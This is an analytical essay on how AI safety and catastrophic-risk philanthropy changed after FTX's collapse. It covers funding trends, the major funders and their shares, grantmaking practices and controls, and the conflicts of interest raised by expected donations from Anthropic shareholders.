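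The two counts of the largest funder's grants differ widely for 2024. The outsiders used a narrower definition of AI safety and could count only published grants. Even in 2026, the public database left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organisation. The rise from $64 million to $409 million in the outsiders' column therefore partly reflects a change of method, so the funder's own series is a better guide to growth.

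Totals for 2021 and 2022 are even harder to use, because grant lists usually put the full amount of a multi-year grant in its first year. For example, an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years.

All these figures leave out companies' own safety teams. *An Overview* estimated that four AI companies together spent about $32 million a year on theirs (range $19 million to $54 million), and described the estimate as probably too low.

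The staff figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in non-technical work, such as policy, grew from 100 to 500. ChatGPT would explain the faster growth in non-technical work better than scandal would, since policy work was at least as exposed to bad publicity as research. The two groups together grew by about 40% a year. The analysis used a revised model that raised its estimates for earlier years, so the true growth was probably slower. Readers also pointed out dozens of organisations it had missed. With only two years of data, it can't show whether hiring dipped in 2023.

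FTX's collapse is the only shock that clearly shows up in annual funding totals. The OpenAI board's failure, the misconduct reports and the government's campaign had no obvious effect on them, though funding has grown so fast that a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

### Did the money fall?

AI safety funding fell in 2023. The Future Fund had promised roughly $32 million to AI safety in seven months of 2022, a rate of about $55 million a year. Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave about $76 million in 2023. If the Future Fund had kept up its pace and the other two had given the same amounts, the total would have been about $131 million. On that estimate, the field lost about 42% of what it would have received from its main funders.

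Losing two years of FTX funding would have cost AI safety about $110 million. That looks small now, because Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that amount in August 2026 alone.

But later funding can't fully replace earlier funding, because organisations need time to hire and learn. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project, a summer programme for people who wanted to do AI safety research, which had five fellows in its first cohort. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in the field, according to Coefficient Giving. If a student had needed such a grant in early 2023 and given up without it, more funding in 2026 could not restore those years of training.

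The best evidence on catastrophic risk as a whole is the inflation-adjusted grant records in Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*. A reader calculated from them that funding for long-term risks fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 23% for animal welfare and 21% for movement-building. Jacco first described a steady decline since FTX, but withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders, some of which, such as Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund, had increased their giving.

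Biosecurity funding has also risen quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. Smaller groups outside AI did worse. One reader of Jacco's figures pointed out that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had made large cuts, and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had shrunk. In Jacco's rough breakdown, Open Philanthropy's funding for risks other than AI held steady, so these groups may have lost funding to others in their own fields.

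### Were awkward projects lost or only delayed?

In October 2025, after more than a year, Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it had closed, namely digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. Other donors also fund work it had avoided. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, lists AI welfare (what people might owe to AI systems) as one of its subjects.

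Moskovitz also found a way to fund projects without choosing each one himself, similar to his old idea of giving a lump sum to an independent body. In 2026 he supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. He also joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka announced in July. That round was likely to distribute about $45 million, with grants recommended by evaluators including Habryka and Yudkowsky. Moskovitz had once refused to be responsible for the rationalist community, but he now lets some of its best-known members advise on where some of his money goes.

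Small grants to individuals suffered more. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public records list only 20 for 2025, worth $1.2 million. When it closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Tighter rules after FTX may have contributed, although any careful charity would find such grants awkward.

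Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by November. By then BlueDot Impact had made more than 1,200 small grants, almost all of them in 2026, and was taking an average of five days to decide on requests for up to $20,000. Manifund made 144 grants in 2025, but getting a few thousand dollars was probably harder that year than in 2022 or 2026.

The Future Fund's method of giving outsiders their own grant budgets also survived. In January 2024 one such regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $190,000 to a project run by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They produced a test of whether AI models know how to make weapons of mass destruction. Researchers trying to make models forget dangerous knowledge now use it as a standard test. Another early grant, of $38,000, went to ChinaTalk, then a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year. Both examples come from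 *Regranting in 2026*, which argues for the method and so features its successes. SFF now gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve quick grants. These total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started.

Theoretical and strategic work has been declining as a share of the field for longer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classed 67% of the field's milestones between 2005 and 2013 as foundations or strategy, but only 6% of those between 2024 and 2026. Much of this decline would have happened anyway, because researchers can now test on real models what they once had to reason about. Good Ventures' caution about futurism probably made the decline a little worse.

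The awkward work that came back was on well-known subjects with persistent advocates. Nobody can count the projects that people never proposed, so this record may make other work seem to have fared better than it did.

### Did the new controls fit the failure?

Before FTX collapsed in 2022, nobody had examined where its money came from, some projects had spent promised money before it arrived, and Effective Ventures had grown faster than its management. Effective Ventures' new controls addressed its own weaknesses fairly well, and since it broke up, a claim against one project no longer threatens the others. But its background checks would probably still miss another donor like Bankman-Fried.

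Coefficient Giving has become faster at making grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The Future Fund also moved quickly, answering most regrantors' proposals within 72 hours, but fast approvals didn't cause FTX's fraud, and slower ones wouldn't have exposed it. Coefficient Giving can make grants quickly and still be careful about donors.

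Rapid growth at the organisations that receive the money is a bigger danger. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to have around 50 within a year. Effective Ventures grew in much the same way, and its management could not keep up.

When Coefficient Giving explains how it helps organisations expand, it mentions computing power, higher salaries and larger ambitions, but not accountants or trustees, though it may well check for them. A simple rule would be to pay for a finance director in the first year of any grant that more than doubles an organisation's budget. If a group's budget grew from $5 million to $15 million, a $200,000 salary would be just over 1% of the new total.

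### Did public warnings become quieter or clearer?

Warnings about AI became more prominent, partly because different people were giving them. In 2022 most came from researchers and philosophers close to the movement. Berger and Oehlsen point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since all said that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority alongside preventing nuclear war. Departing OpenAI staff described what they had seen, and in 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Better AI models were probably the main reason for the change, and most of these people weren't responding to any scandal in the charities.

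The movement said less about itself. Effective Ventures restricted comment on FTX for more than a year, many members stopped using the movement's name, and Coefficient Giving replaced its full grants database with selected lists. As a result, the public heard more about the danger and less about who paid the people describing it, and the government's allies exploited that gap.

Funders also influence how grantees speak. The company that runs SFF's grant process says it won't work with people who spread calls for violence and won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026, three days after announcing its grants, SFF withdrew one because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

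A ban on calls for violence protects people and is easy to understand, but a ban on inflaming debate is harder to apply, because a plain statement that AI could kill everyone would inflame some people. SFF now asks nine outside organisations for non-binding advice on disputed proposals, which could make its judgements less arbitrary. But applicants who can't tell what the rule forbids will probably avoid anything that might break it, as Open Philanthropy's staff did when they couldn't tell what Moskovitz would dislike.

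Other funders want more public argument. The Future of Life Institute pays people to make videos and other media about AI, and prioritizes work on the companies' "race-to-replace" and on loss of control. A campaigner whom one funder finds too harsh can apply to another.

Some restraint may be justified. Berger suspected that safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes that contributed to the backlash in 2024, and noted that the first version of California's AI bill seemed to have mobilised thoughtful opponents. He attributed some of the opposition to AI's growing economic and strategic importance, but said it was hard to know how much of it was inevitable.

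### Who pays now

The two largest sources still provide most of the money, but their share has probably fallen:

| Measure | Two largest sources | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth promised to all causes, 2021 | Good Ventures and FTX | 85% |
| Longtermist grants expected in 2022 | Open Philanthropy and FTX | 80–86% |
| AI safety grants in 2025 | Coefficient Giving and Longview | 83% |
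| AI safety grants expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation | 67% |

The last two rows use Manifund's table of 13 funders, which totals about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of its figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The rows also measure different things, so a fall of a few points between them would not be evidence of a real decline.

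The drop to 67% depends on counting money from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026 for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants. If none of this money is counted, Longview is again the second-largest source, and the top two provide 75%.

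Forecasts of AI safety funding have often been too high. A reader of *An Overview* expected the Future of Life Institute to give up to $30 million for AI safety in 2024, but a later estimate was $5 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money doesn't seem to have arrived.

Moskovitz's influence is also wider than Coefficient Giving's row suggests, because he gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons too. But some of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes from other donors. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell move around 80% of the money in effective giving as a whole, including global health, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*.

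A better measure of fragility is how much funding would remain if the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, stopped giving. The other funders gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026, which is more than all funders combined gave in 2025. Even if only half of that arrives, the field could survive losing Coefficient Giving, though with deep cuts. It probably couldn't have done so in 2023.

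### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Many employees also own shares. If the founders and employees give to the causes they already care about, AI safety could gain a larger source of money than Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving doesn't know how much of the money will come, or when, but wants organisations to grow now so that they can use it. One of its grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the wider increase in giving at $40 billion. Neither figure is for Anthropic alone.

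This expectation is the closest parallel to FTX. In 2021 people in the movement counted $16.5 billion of FTX's wealth as committed to good causes. The Future Fund eventually promised about $210 million, or just over 1% of that. An AI safety group that uses a two-year grant to increase its spending from $5 million to $15 million a year may be counting on Anthropic's donors to fund it afterward. If their money arrives a year late, the group will have to find another $15 million or lay off most of its staff, while many similar groups are also looking for money.

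As with FTX, the wealth depends on one company's share price. The donors are often friends, relatives or former colleagues of the people who would receive the money, which makes awkward questions harder to ask.

Unlike FTX, whose customers' money Bankman-Fried gave away, Anthropic sells AI services and holds no deposits. A fall in its shares would make its donors poorer but wouldn't normally let creditors demand old gifts back. A public company must also publish audited accounts, which would have made FTX's fraud much harder to hide. But investors will have little control, because one share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock elects a majority of the board.

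The money would also come from many people, who can disagree with one another. If one donor were disgraced, the others could still give, although a disaster at Anthropic would harm all of them.

Dependence on Anthropic would be worse than dependence on FTX in one respect, because Anthropic is one of the companies that AI safety researchers study, while FTX had little reason to care what they concluded. Suppose a donor's foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and a policy group it supports campaigns for a licensing law that would lower their price by 10%. The foundation would then have $100 million less for future grants. The donor may accept that loss without complaint, but the group will know that the law it wants would cause it.

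Some funders have prepared for this problem. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that a change in AI policy couldn't raise or lower the value of their own funds. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to distribute about $100 million in 2026, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It can therefore fund work that donors from Anthropic might prefer to avoid, though its budget is about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's.

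### Three verdicts

People who think the reforms made the field sturdier can point to separate legal structures, better managers and more funders. In California and New York, critics of AI companies can now appeal to laws as well as to friends inside the companies.

This is right about the legal structures, but the new funders came mostly because AI had become important and had made some people rich. The reforms probably had little to do with it. The field's money may also be more exposed to a stock market crash than one would expect from the number of funders. Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, the OpenAI Foundation holds shares in OpenAI, and the next large donors will hold shares in Anthropic. A collapse in the value of AI companies could shrink all three at once, as the falls in cryptocurrency and Meta shares shrank donors' fortunes in 2022.

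A second group of critics thinks caution made the field slower and less original. Coefficient Giving's figures help their case. It committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to commit six times as much in 2026. It also now argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, in which case its slowness in 2023 and 2024 made its grants less valuable.

But most of that slowness seems to have come from a shortage of grantmakers. A new grantmaker is likely to direct more than $30 million in the first year, so hiring ten fewer could hold back $300 million. Scandal may have put some candidates off, but Berger didn't mention it when he explained the delay. The loss of originality is easier to connect to caution because of the Good Ventures cuts. The sums were small, but the delay in conservative policy work was harmful because it came as Republicans took control of Washington.

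The third view is that the changes were cosmetic, because the movement's ties to the AI industry remain. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Torres (2026) calls Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, and expects its listing to send the movement billions of dollars. Torres sees a repeat of what happened with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had encouraged him to get rich to give, and the movement then helped to promote his modest image.

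The ties go back to Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested. SFF, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic, four of the 13 funders in Manifund's table, therefore either invested in that round or are backed by someone who did. None of the reforms after FTX was meant to change these ties.

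The reforms as a whole were more than "cosmetic". Effective Ventures' new rules dealt with weak management and conflicts of interest, which were real causes of its trouble. The movement has done less about its closeness to industry, which is a separate problem. Torres's comparison with Bankman-Fried is less convincing about fraud, because nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic's money is stolen. It is more convincing about flattery, because a movement that expects billions from a company's founders has a strong reason to think well of them.

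Williams's claim that the industry's influence stops the movement from opposing AI is harder to settle. Berger wrote in 2025 that he expected AI's most likely effects to be "profoundly positive", which suggests he doesn't want to stop it. But Karnofsky had written much the same in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's money can't have created the belief, though it could still make the belief harder to abandon.

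Some people with ties to Anthropic do challenge the industry. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. SFF has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has attacked utilitarians at AI companies in the magazine that published Williams, arguing that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. A fair test of independence would be whether groups that depend on gifts of Anthropic shares publish findings that lower the price of those shares, but most of that money hasn't arrived yet.
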